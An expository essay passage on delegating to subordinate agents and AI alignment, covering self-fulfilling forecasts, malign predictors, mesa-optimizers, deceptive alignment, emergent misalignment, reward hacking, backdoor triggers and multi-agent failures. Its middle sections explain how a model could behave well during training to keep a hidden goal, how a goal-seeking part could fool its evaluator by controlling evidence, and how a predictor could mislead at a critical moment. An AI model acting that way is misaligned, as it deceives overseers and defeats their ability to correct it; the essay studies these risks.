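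Changing the penalty can help, but only up to a point. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast is the only best one whenever forecasts have no effect on events. The squared penalty is strictly proper, and the bank example shows that this is not enough. In fact, for every strictly proper rule there is some way for the world to respond that makes a dishonest forecast score best. One can, however, tune a rule so that the best forecast is close to honest. For example, let *y* be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and pay the forecaster

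e⁴⁰ᵖ × [1 + 40(*y* − *p*)]

The forecaster now does best by announcing 0.6, which makes the true probability 0.58. The rule is hardly practical, since the payments and fines run into the billions. It also favours high forecasts. If depositors' responses made both 0.2 and 0.8 self-consistent, the forecaster would do better by announcing a probability near 0.8. The controller would then receive an almost exactly accurate forecast of a failure that the forecaster had helped to cause.

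#### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a company that builds a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that people will act on its answers. Several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so its choice of answer would also determine which one came true.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) doubted that such a machine would look for self-fulfilling answers by default. While it is still computing an answer, that answer is not yet available to it. It also has no special knowledge of itself, just as having a brain does not make anyone a neuroscientist. Its model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes accurate predictions, but not the fact that its own calculations produce those predictions.

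Others in the discussion replied that training could make the connection. If a machine's answers affect the data its trainers score it on, a version that finds self-fulfilling answers will score better, and training will tend to keep it. Demski added that such answers can arise without anyone searching for them. If a man often asks the machine what he will do next and usually does what it says, his behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its answers make him more regular still.

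Maxwell argued in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that even a rough description of itself could be enough for a predictor to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One reader gave the example of a machine that believes the box on the desk, which is in fact the machine itself, always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. When somebody asks whether their digital records will survive for a century, the machine works out what the box would say. A pessimistic answer would make the person neglect the records and buy paper, which requires paperclips. The machine gives that answer because it will turn out to be correct, and so it behaves as it believed the box would.

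The controller can weaken the connection between the machine's answers and events. It can train the machine only on data that its answers could not have affected, then stop the training before anyone uses the machine. It can also ask the machine what would happen in a world without such machines. Both methods reduce the reward for steering events, but with the second, the controller no longer learns what will happen in the actual world, where people do read forecasts.

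### A forecaster that waits

These forecasters have no goal other than accuracy. A forecaster with other goals could predict honestly for years so that people rely on it, then give a false answer when the answer matters most. The best-known version of this worry concerns *universal induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and the program loses weight whenever it predicts badly.

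Christiano argued in 2016 that some of the hypotheses that universal induction weights most heavily might be malign. Short programs can describe entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Those beings might realise that someone elsewhere is making decisions by universal induction. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could make part of their own universe match the data that person has seen so far, and then depart from it at a critical moment. A program that described their universe and pointed to that part would be a hypothesis that had predicted the data correctly until that moment.

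The argument also requires this program to be about as short as the honest one, or shorter. This program describes a universe whose inhabitants imitate our universe, but it needs no separate description of the inhabitants, because they arise from the laws of their universe. The honest program must describe a universe too, and specify where in it the data are. Christiano thought that the beings could shorten their program by imitating only data on which important decisions depend. Critics reply that the beings would have to guess which data those are, and that groups with opposing aims would compete for the same influence. Nobody has calculated the lengths, so this part of the argument remains a guess.

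A more practical reply is that nobody can run universal induction, because it would take infinite computing power. Real predictors use far fewer hypotheses, and a predictor that penalises slow programs would give little weight to programs that simulate a universe. This makes Christiano's beings an unlikely danger in practice. It does not rule out a simpler malign predictor, such as a mesa-optimizer with its own goals that arises inside a trained system.

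#### What a bound on error protects

Universal induction has a guarantee that seems to answer the worry. If one predictor in a collection is always right and starts with a share *w* of the total weight, the collection as a whole can assign the true outcome a probability below one half at most log₂(1/*w*) times. Each time it does, the predictors that were wrong lose their weight, and the share of the one that is always right more than doubles. If that share started at 1/1,024, this can happen at most ten times, however many predictions the collection makes.

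Suppose a malign predictor has the other 1,023 parts of the weight. For a million days both predictors are correct and their shares do not change. Then engineers ask whether a dam will hold. The honest predictor says it will break and the malign one says it will hold. The engineers follow the prediction with more weight and do not evacuate the town. When the dam breaks, the malign predictor loses all its weight, and the collection never errs again. The collection has made one mistake in a million and one predictions, which is well within the guarantee.

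The bound protects a controller whose mistakes all cost about the same. If each mistake costs £100, a bound of ten mistakes limits the loss to £1,000. The bound doesn't give this protection when a single mistake can destroy a town, because it limits how many mistakes the controller makes but not when it makes them. It also assumes that the collection includes an honest predictor and that the controller eventually finds out what happened. A predictor that brings about what it predicts loses no weight, so the bound doesn't stop the forecaster that ruins the bank.

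Watching for longer does not solve the problem. Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in an essay for the AI safety institute MIRI, consider a program that should only ever print 1, where printing 0 would be catastrophic. If nobody can read the code, no general formula can give a safe testing time, because the longest possible wait before a first 0 grows with the program's length faster than any function a computer can calculate. Shorter programs have less room for a hidden exception, but that makes them only somewhat more trustworthy.

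Telling the predictor which answers matter most would not obviously help either, because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a malign predictor needs exactly that information. A better defence is to look for disagreement. The engineers could ask for an independent inspection whenever any predictor with at least 1/2,000 of the weight disagrees. The honest predictor's disagreement would then have triggered an inspection and saved the town. This works if an inspection can settle the matter in time. A lower threshold catches more malign predictors but also leads to more inspections triggered by poor ones.

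### When one part deceives another

The malign forecaster misleads the part of the agent that acts, but the acting part can also deceive the forecaster. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with two parts, one that seeks only accurate beliefs and one that pursues goals. The second part uses the first part's beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to convince the first part that it has succeeded than to succeed.

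Suppose the goal-pursuing part of a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the belief-forming part concludes that the kitchen is clean. Cleaning takes an hour, but switching off the light takes a second and hides the dirt. This won't work if the belief-forming part knows that dark rooms can be dirty. Otherwise, it will report a clean kitchen, and neither part will have any reason to correct the mistake. The belief-forming part still aims to predict accurately, but the other part misleads it by controlling its evidence.

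Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and say that treating the two parts as separate agents is not very realistic. But even without complete separation, the problem can arise wherever one process selects actions by their effect on another process's estimate. They note that making the belief-forming part much stronger could also go badly. This seems right, since a part that optimizes only for accuracy would favor a kitchen that is always dirty over one whose state is hard to predict.

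They therefore want designs that are *robust to relative scale*, meaning that safety does not depend on the parts being about equally capable. One way to reduce the danger in the robot is to have it judge plans before acting, by predicting the state of the kitchen under each plan and scoring that state instead of what it will later believe. Switching off the light would not raise a plan's score, because the robot would predict that the dirt will still be there. But the robot still needs a source for these predictions, and the goal-pursuing part must not be able to tamper with them.

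## Subordinates found by search, and the goals they acquire

Designers gave each part of the cleaning robot its goal. A controller that doesn't know how to do a job may be unable to design the part it needs, but it can try many candidates and keep the one that does best. Shareholders do something similar when they hire a chief executive on past results, without being able to see what the candidates wanted.

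In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. They give three reasons an agent might have such parts, which they call subgoals, pointers and search.

In their example of a subgoal, an agent that builds houses starts a subordinate to build the stairs. If the subordinate cares only about stairs, it may take space from the kitchen to build better ones, so it should want stairs only as part of a house. But a subordinate that understood everything a house needs would be a second house-builder, and the controller would have saved no work. The delegated goal therefore has to be narrower than the controller's goal but still refer to it. This is hard because the subordinate may find it easier to fool the controller than to do the work, like the cleaning robot that switches off the light.

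Demski and Garrabrant think these problems may be manageable when people design the parts themselves. They worry more about parts found by search. Once people have divided a problem as far as they can, they have to rely on trial and error. For instance, it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system itself. If the problem is hard enough, the search may find something that itself searches for solutions and judges them by a standard nobody chose.

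The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument assumes parts with long-term goals. He was commenting on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum version of this part of the essay. He gave the example that when he writes a post, he tries to make it good and rarely thinks about how it serves his other goals, but he doesn't recheck every word or make each sentence as informative as possible. He suggested that a subgoal can come with limits on time, on the available actions, or on unusual strategies. For example, a coffee process that gave up after ten minutes and never left the kitchen would cause little trouble.

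Neither author answered Shah in the discussion. Their essay does consider a similar idea, searching for good ways to build stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs, but they worry that a powerful search may find something that cares anyway. Shah's limits are a good answer where a designer can write them into the subordinate, but a search keeps whatever scores well, whether or not it has those limits.

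A reader asked Garrabrant how a part that seeks accurate beliefs could become too strong. He replied that it might make the world more predictable, but called this scenario "pretty unrealistic". He thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction than to have a part that pursued exactly the goal its programmers intended. If he is right, the coffee process is an unusually simple case, because it does pursue the goal it was given.

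Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a part's surroundings can also limit it. One of the models he worked on only chose which items to show a user. He argued that even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little harm, because it would control nothing else. This kind of limit protects a controller whose task needs only a narrow range of outputs, but it helps less when the subordinate has to write and run programs.

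### A planner that nobody designed

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined how search could produce such parts in machine learning. A training algorithm adjusts the many numbers in a neural network to improve the network's score on a set of tasks. They call the algorithm the *base optimizer* and the score the *base objective*. The trained network may itself search through possible plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

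Whether something is an optimizer, in their sense, depends on how it works inside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer searched for a way to do this and the cap itself doesn't search. This definition is stricter than Dennett's test, which requires only that treating a thing as if it had goals helps to predict what it does.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a small agent hidden inside it. The base optimizer is normally a simple algorithm that doesn't decide to delegate anything, so the controllers are the people who train the network, and the network is the subordinate they find by training.

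A subordinate found by search can acquire the wrong goal in two ways. The base objective may differ from what people want, as test scores differ from a good education. Closing that gap is the *outer alignment* problem. The mesa-objective may also differ from the base objective. Closing that gap is the *inner alignment* problem, which would remain even if the base objective matched what people want.

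### When training favours a planner

A network doesn't need to plan to play noughts and crosses, because a few rules are enough. Chess has too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 had search built in. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that varied tasks favour networks that can work out what to do in each new situation.

They support this with a simple model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates still under consideration. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of search in each situation costs *f*(*x*). The rest goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly, and the base optimizer has to divide this tuning among *N* kinds of situation that each need completely different behaviour. The total for each situation is

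(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

The model assumes that the base optimizer chooses the *x* that maximizes this. If *P* = 100 and, for simplicity, *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* is *N*/2, up to a limit of 10, where *f*(*x*) uses up all of *P*.

| Kinds of situation | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
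| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search raises the total by 1 per cent when there are two kinds of situation and doubles it when there are 20. The model overestimates the advantage if situations have much in common, because tuning for one then helps with others. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

Their other argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a general method for solving mazes may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Training on a single maze could then produce a network that can solve any maze. Larger networks and networks with memory also have more room for planning. Tasks that involve predicting people might encourage planning too, since a network could reuse what it had learned about how people plan.

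Other conditions make planners less likely. Most training works by small improvements, and a planner may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Developers can also train on narrow tasks, build the search into the system themselves, or penalise slow networks. The penalty may make planners rarer but the remaining ones less trustworthy, because a network with little time to compute does better by pursuing a convenient proxy than by working out each time how its actions affect the base objective.

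### How a wrong goal can pass the test

Training selects a network for its behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the objective of reaching doors and the objective of reaching red things work equally well. If a later maze has a blue door and a red chair, an agent that learned the objective of reaching red things will skilfully navigate to the chair.

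"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training tasks but not reliably elsewhere. The paper's examples of pseudo-alignment mostly involve a cleaning robot.

- In *proxy alignment*, the robot pursues something that usually goes with a clean floor. If it wants to sweep dusty floors, it may scatter the dust again so that it can continue. If it wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, it may empty the plant pots.
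- In *approximate alignment*, the robot's objective is a rough copy of the base objective, perhaps because the network cannot represent the original exactly.
- In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake keeps the robot useful. A robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist may clean because it believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will stop when it learns otherwise.
- In *deceptive alignment*, the robot knows what its trainers reward and does it to stop them from changing its objective.

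Proxies have the practical advantage of being easier to act on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later, which is much harder than simply disliking pain.

They illustrate deceptive alignment with a small grid. The trainers want a robot to go to corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. It knows there will be two rounds of training and three rounds afterwards. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective, and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in all three later rounds. With *d* rounds after training, the robot reaches B once if it reveals its goal and *d* times if it hides it, so deception gets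 it more visits whenever *d* is above 1.

For this to happen, the robot's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, and the robot must know roughly what its trainers reward and expect the threat of modification to end. If it cared only about the current round, it would go straight to B and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues see no guarantee that longer training solves the problem. Once a deceptive network behaves perfectly, its own objective no longer affects its score, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change.

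Demski and Garrabrant consider rehearsing the end of training many times, so that the network can never be sure training is over. They doubt this would be enough, because a deceptive network, like a malign predictor, can perform well on average and still misbehave at the worst possible moment.

### Evolution and contraception

The usual example of a search that produced planners is natural selection. It favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and some of those genes built brains that plan. But people mostly want food, company, sex and freedom from pain, desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. For nearly all of human history, wanting sex led to children whether or not anybody wanted them. Contraception broke that connection, and many people now use their intelligence to have sex without having children.

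In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, human desires are proxies that agreed with the base objective until circumstances changed. They offer evolution as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that a search can produce a planner whose goal differs from the base objective, but they do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

Part of the problem is that natural selection has no goals, so a couple who decide not to have children aren't going against anyone's wishes. MIRI's version of the essay concedes that evolution can be described as an optimizer for many things, or for none, but argues that an agent who did want to maximise reproduction might use a process that looked like evolution.

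Natural selection also works through a bottleneck, DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Ordinary training has no such bottleneck, because the algorithm sets each of the network's parameters directly. Hubinger and colleagues think the bottleneck favours compact designs and therefore planners. If so, the evolution of human planning is weaker evidence that training will produce planners.

Evolution and training also give their products different information. Early humans could not see genes or learn how their actions affected their genes, so a desire to spread them would have needed inborn knowledge of genetics. A language model, by contrast, can read a description of what its developers want. This makes the intended goal easier to learn, but also makes deception easier.

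Unlike natural selection, developers can also look for the equivalent of contraception and prepare a system for it before deployment. For example, someone training the door-seeking agent can add a few blue doors. How much this helps depends on whether developers can think of the changes that will matter.

### The argument step by step

The case for expecting trouble from learned goals can be set out as follows:

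1. Training selects networks by their behaviour on the training tasks.
2. On hard and varied tasks, the networks it selects will search for actions by an internal objective.
3. Several objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, and many of them are not the intended one.
4. The network will later meet situations in which those objectives recommend different actions.
5. It will still be capable enough there to pursue its own objective effectively.

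If all five claims are true, some networks will skilfully pursue something that nobody wanted. The claim that training selects by behaviour mostly describes current practice, though developers also mildly penalise complexity. Situations will almost certainly change for any system that people use for long.

The claim about internal search is the easiest to doubt, because a network could play well by combining many learned rules without representing an objective anywhere. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because the term lacked a precise definition and networks were difficult to read. They also left open whether a network needs search to pursue a coherent objective, and whether search is enough.

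However, a network can diverge without internal search. A habit of moving towards red things would take an agent to the red chair as surely as a plan would. Search matters more for the worst outcomes, because an agent that only follows habits is unlikely to invent a new way to reach a goal, and it has no objective that it could deceive its trainers to protect.

A related objection is that a trained system may have no stable goal. It might behave as if it wanted one thing in one context and something else in another. Deceptive alignment, unlike proxy alignment, requires more stability than this, because the network has to keep the same objective from training until after its release.

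One can also question whether a wrong objective is likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that as the intended objective gets more complex, it becomes exponentially harder to distinguish from every simpler one. An objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million possible shorter descriptions, and one that takes 30 bits has about a billion. But one well-chosen example can rule out many alternatives at once. A maze with a blue door, for instance, counts against every objective that depends on doors being red. The number of alternatives therefore matters less than whether any of them matches the intended objective on every example the developers thought to include.

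### What experiments on trained systems have found

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often went past it to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles well. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. The experiment supports every step of the argument except the one about search, because a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour.

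Later work found that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior well outside that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

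In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the total and all contained a poison, while the rest were safe. The researchers then asked the model general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version related to fish or the sea. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. In one question, the user said they were bored on a road trip. When this was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

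The recipes fit the lesson "put poison in fish recipes" perfectly, but they fit "be harmful when the sea comes up" just as well, and the model seems to have partly learned something like the latter. The developers had deliberately taught a bad behaviour, but had not taught the model to extend it to fishing trips. Because the bad behaviour was deliberate, the experiment does not show good training producing a bad result.

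The same thing happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22 per cent. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code also brought the rate on standard questions to zero, but it didn't remove the effect of the formatting instruction.

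#### Reward hacking and what followed

A model is *reward hacking* when it exploits a flaw in its scoring, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. In a November 2025 paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else models learn when they learn to reward hack. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found emergent misalignment in a realistic training set-up. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

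Anthropic's researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to exploit the scoring can do so without becoming the kind of model that breaks rules. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and they recommended it for training real products.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation instruction can itself trigger the behaviour it permits. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that, without inoculation, led it to call itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked its name in a certain format. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction after training, and almost never did without it. Some also did so when told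 never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs, and training with a different inoculation instruction produced a much narrower trigger.

These models learned from examples that another source had written, while Anthropic's models presumably learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested conditions closer to Anthropic's. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that permitted it. When they later repeated the instruction with other questions, models trained on another model's answers gave misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time, and models trained on their own answers about 12 per cent. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3 per cent of the time when its training data included another model's written reasoning, compared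 with 18 per cent in an earlier set-up without reasoning. Training on a model's own answers and including reasoning both seem to reduce misalignment, but neither eliminates it.

This evidence gives some support to the objection about stable goals. The same model appears harmless or harmful depending on a few words in its instructions, and one would not expect that of a planner with a single fixed objective. But an unstable goal can be as troublesome for the controller as a stable one, because developers who do not know which cue matters will test the model, find nothing wrong and release it.

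The experiments also don't show deceptive alignment. A model that misbehaves only when somebody mentions fish need not detect that it is being tested or have a goal of avoiding modification. In 2024, Hubinger and others deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when given a trigger, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. This suggests that developers might fail to remove a deceptive goal once a model has it, but it doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

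### Language models that delegate to one another

Developers also build systems in which one language model divides up a task and hands the pieces to others. These systems often fail, even though people write the delegated goals in words. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates between 41 and 87 per cent for seven such systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks.

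Six experts read over 150 records of these systems at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. An AI model then used their definitions to label all 1,642 records in the collection. Its labels agreed well, though not perfectly, with the experts'.

| Category | Share of failures | Common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished |
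| "Inter-agent misalignment" | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect or missing checks |

The name of the middle category is misleading here. Cemri and colleagues define it as a breakdown in the flow of information, and none of its six types is a conflict between goals. In one case, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't say so, and the supervisor didn't ask. They kept trying the wrong username until the task failed. Both agents were trying to log in, so their goals had not diverged. The failure resembles the loss of control that Williamson expected between a firm's layers even when everybody wants the same thing.

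Later work repeats the confusion. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "conflicting objectives" among the problems that Cemri and colleagues found. The closest failure type in their study is probably a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which made up 13.2 per cent of failures. An agent with a hidden goal might show such a mismatch, but so might one that loses track of its plan.

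Better organisation helped to some extent. ChatDev imitates a software company, and its product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4 per cent increase in the success rate. The existing checks were often superficial, and passed a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check of whether the program did what the user had asked brought an improvement of 15.6 per cent.

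These gains came without changing the underlying model, so poor organisation caused at least some of the failures, but many remained. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Delegation may also be unnecessary for many of these tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as or better than a group, at much lower cost.

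Newer research still deals largely with communication. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels, because several causes often interact. Its categories are meant to help developers notice failures early, but they still need testing in systems that people actually use.

Conflicting goals would require a different kind of study. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", through unreliability, from agents that "fail competently", by pursuing their own goals in ways that harm the group. The systems that Cemri and colleagues examined probably contained few agents of the second kind. In any one test, all of a system's agents ran on the same model and had roles in a shared task, so they had little reason to compete. Finding few conflicts in these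 systems is weak evidence about systems whose agents work for different people or receive different rewards.

A controller can sometimes tell the two apart by supplying the missing information. If somebody had told the supervisor about the phone number, both agents would presumably have used it, ending the problem. The coffee process would keep looking for coffee even after learning that tea was ready, because it never lacked information. The check is less reliable when the subordinate knows about it, since a deceptively aligned agent would accept the correction for as long as it expected somebody to look at the result.

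## Close supervision compared with trust

A controller that doubts a subordinate's goals can restrict it and watch it closely, or it can look for a subordinate that needs less watching. In *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, plex calls a part *managed* if another part sets limits on it and can enforce them, and *unmanaged* if it is free to pursue whatever it prefers. The limits can apply to several things:

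- **What the part may pursue.** A managed part works within a defined area, such as getting coffee from the kitchen.
- **What it may consider.** Its manager can give it blind spots, so that going to the coffee shop never occurs to it.
- **What it can resist.** Its manager can threaten it, and it loses influence if it works against the manager's goals.
- **Whether it stays as it is.** Its manager can change it without its consent.

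For plex, close supervision and trust are two ends of a spectrum, although parts seem to cluster towards the ends. But a single scale hides some differences. Dai's number theorist is free to think and do anything, but the controller can replace his interests overnight. Nobody can rewrite what the office manager wants, though his budget is capped at £800,000. It is hard to say which of them is more closely supervised. plex agreed with a commenter who suggested describing the relationship between two agents instead of sorting agents into kinds.

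### How minds might have come to restrain their parts

plex thinks that fights like the one over coffee were once common and costly enough that minds developed general ways to prevent them. A mind might start a subprocess in a closed-off space, make it report what it is doing, and keep a way to switch it off. It might also punish a disobedient process, or reward one that wins approval.

This argument shows that restraints would be useful if brains contained parts that needed them, but plex cites no evidence that brains contain such parts or such restraints. If a person's drives only take turns directing one planner, as the sceptics in the discussion believed, there may be few rival planners to restrain. One sceptic added that "managed" wrongly suggests active control, since many processes do useful work simply because selection kept the ones that did.

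Brain damage provides some evidence that the brain restrains its parts. In 1983, the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with damaged frontal lobes who, without being asked, picked up and used whatever he put in front of them. An undamaged brain presumably holds such actions back. But reaching for a glass is closer to a fixed routine than to a plan, so these patients do not show that the brain restrains parts that can plan.

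As with the drinker's hidden bottle, a goal can lead someone to evade a restraint even if the goal has no planner of its own. A commenter gave the example of someone who was trying to save money but wanted pizza, and felt tempted to buy it quickly, before noticing that it would cost money.

### What a block also blocks

plex claims that closely managed parts are weaker in surprisingly many ways. To keep a part away from a few thoughts or actions, the manager cuts off far more of its ways of thinking. The part then fails so often that the mind cannot build anything on it that needs to be reliable.

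Suppose the coffee process can choose among 1,000 plans, one of which is to break into a closed café. A manager that can recognise this plan can block it alone. But if the manager can only recognise plans that involve leaving the building, and there are 300 of those, it has to block 299 harmless plans as well. The number of harmless plans blocked therefore depends on how precisely the manager can describe what it wants to prevent. This is a problem for delegation, because controllers often delegate jobs they do not understand well.

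Restrictions that make each step slightly less reliable can also make a long task much more likely to fail. If a task takes 20 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If restrictions reduce the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, the task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

These numbers illustrate how the mechanism could work, but they aren't evidence that it does. plex reports observing that managed parts are weaker, but doesn't say in whom or how often. The weakness might also be the reason for the supervision, because people tend to supervise whatever has already proved unreliable.

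An experiment on memory comes closer to testing the idea within one mind. In *Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*, Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016) gave people reminders of things they had learned and, for some reminders, asked them to keep the associated memory out of mind. Between reminders, people saw unrelated pictures of objects in odd places (the Cognitive Neuroscience Society gives the example of a peacock in a parking lot). They had to imagine how each object had got there, and later recall which object had appeared in each scene.

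People were considerably more likely to forget unrelated objects they had seen around the time they were suppressing a memory. More suppression led to more forgetting, and the effect grew with practice. Hulbert and colleagues attribute this to reduced activity in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new events.

This is the pattern plex describes, although the hippocampus is not a subordinate with goals. The brain may also have more precise methods of control. When roadworks close the usual route to work, a driver may be able to suppress the memory of that route and still remember the detour and an errand on the way. If so, the damage in the experiment was wide because the method was crude, and a more precise one might avoid it.

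Some limits make a person more capable. A commenter gave the example of someone who has more energy because they are forced to eat healthily. plex agreed that restrictions can help when they fit what the person wants, but thought that someone who constantly chafed against the diet would lose more than they gained. A limit may also do no harm if the part would never have come near it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate investigates less because the controller may overrule it. Lost options are a separate problem from this lost effort, since a subordinate that overlooks some options may work as hard as ever and still miss the best plan.

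### Selecting parts for trust

plex's alternative is to select parts that already value honesty, transparency, concern for others and *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. Such a part would not need blind spots or threats, because it would prefer not to interfere with the controller. plex thinks this gets the best of both worlds, since neither side has to limit the other.

The controller can keep some control. If it selects a part because that part accepts correction, it can still correct the part but no longer has to overcome resistance.

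Trustworthy parts are hard to tell from imitators. Suppose that 80 of 100 candidates are trustworthy and 20 are imitators. Trustworthy candidates always pass a certain test, while an imitator fails it one time in five. If candidates are removed when they fail, about two imitators remain alongside the 80 trustworthy candidates after ten tests. But if the imitators behave well until the testing ends, as a deceptively aligned network would, all 20 remain.

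Whether to trust a part then depends on how much the controller could gain or lose. Suppose it gains 1 unit by trusting a good part instead of managing it. In the first case, it should trust a candidate that has passed if it would lose less than about 37 units from a betrayal. In the second, the loss would have to be less than 4 units.

A controller that picks the candidate with the fewest reported mistakes may pick an imitator that hides its mistakes over a trustworthy part that admits them. A better test is whether candidates report mistakes the controller already knows about. The controller can also trust a part with work that the controller can undo, and closely control the few actions that it can't undo.

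A person usually has no pool of candidates to select from inside themselves, but Jan Kulveit describes another way to build trust. He says that some people live under something like an "internal dictatorship" and suppress many of their motivations, and that people sometimes even try to delete parts of themselves. He aims instead for a cooperative arrangement in which his desires "trust the whole".

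plex wants the controller to be able to trust its parts, while Kulveit wants the parts to be able to trust the whole. Suppose a student wants to see her friends but has an exam on Friday. Putting it off may be easy if she always sees them after exams, but if she always finds something else to study, the wish to see them is likely to keep interrupting her. Kulveit offers this contrast as an impression of people and a personal aim, and gives no evidence that cooperation works better than suppression. Some desires, such as a craving for a dangerous drug, may be hard to satisfy on any terms.

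### An experiment on control and effort

Experiments with pairs of people can test whether control makes a subordinate less willing to help. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), the subordinate started with 120 points and the controller with none. The subordinate could give up any number of points, and the controller received two for each one given up.

Before this, the controller decided whether to require the subordinate to give up a minimum number of points, which was 5, 10 or 20 depending on the version of the experiment. Subordinates stated how much they would give up with and without the requirement. A purely selfish subordinate would give up exactly the minimum if required and nothing otherwise, so a controller who expected only selfishness would always impose the minimum.

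| Minimum available to the controller | Average given up if the controller imposed it | Average given up if the controller did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Requiring subordinates to give at least 5 halved the average amount they gave, while requiring at least 20 made little difference. A minimum forced selfish people to give something, but most subordinates gave less when the controller imposed one. Many of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

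Let *q* be the share of selfish subordinates, *m* the minimum, and *d* the average amount by which the others reduce what they give. Control benefits the controller only if

*qm* > (1 − *q*)*d*

If half of the subordinates are selfish, imposing a minimum of 5 points raises total contributions only if the others reduce theirs by less than 5 points on average. A minimum of 20 gets more from the selfish subordinates and leaves the others less room to cut back.

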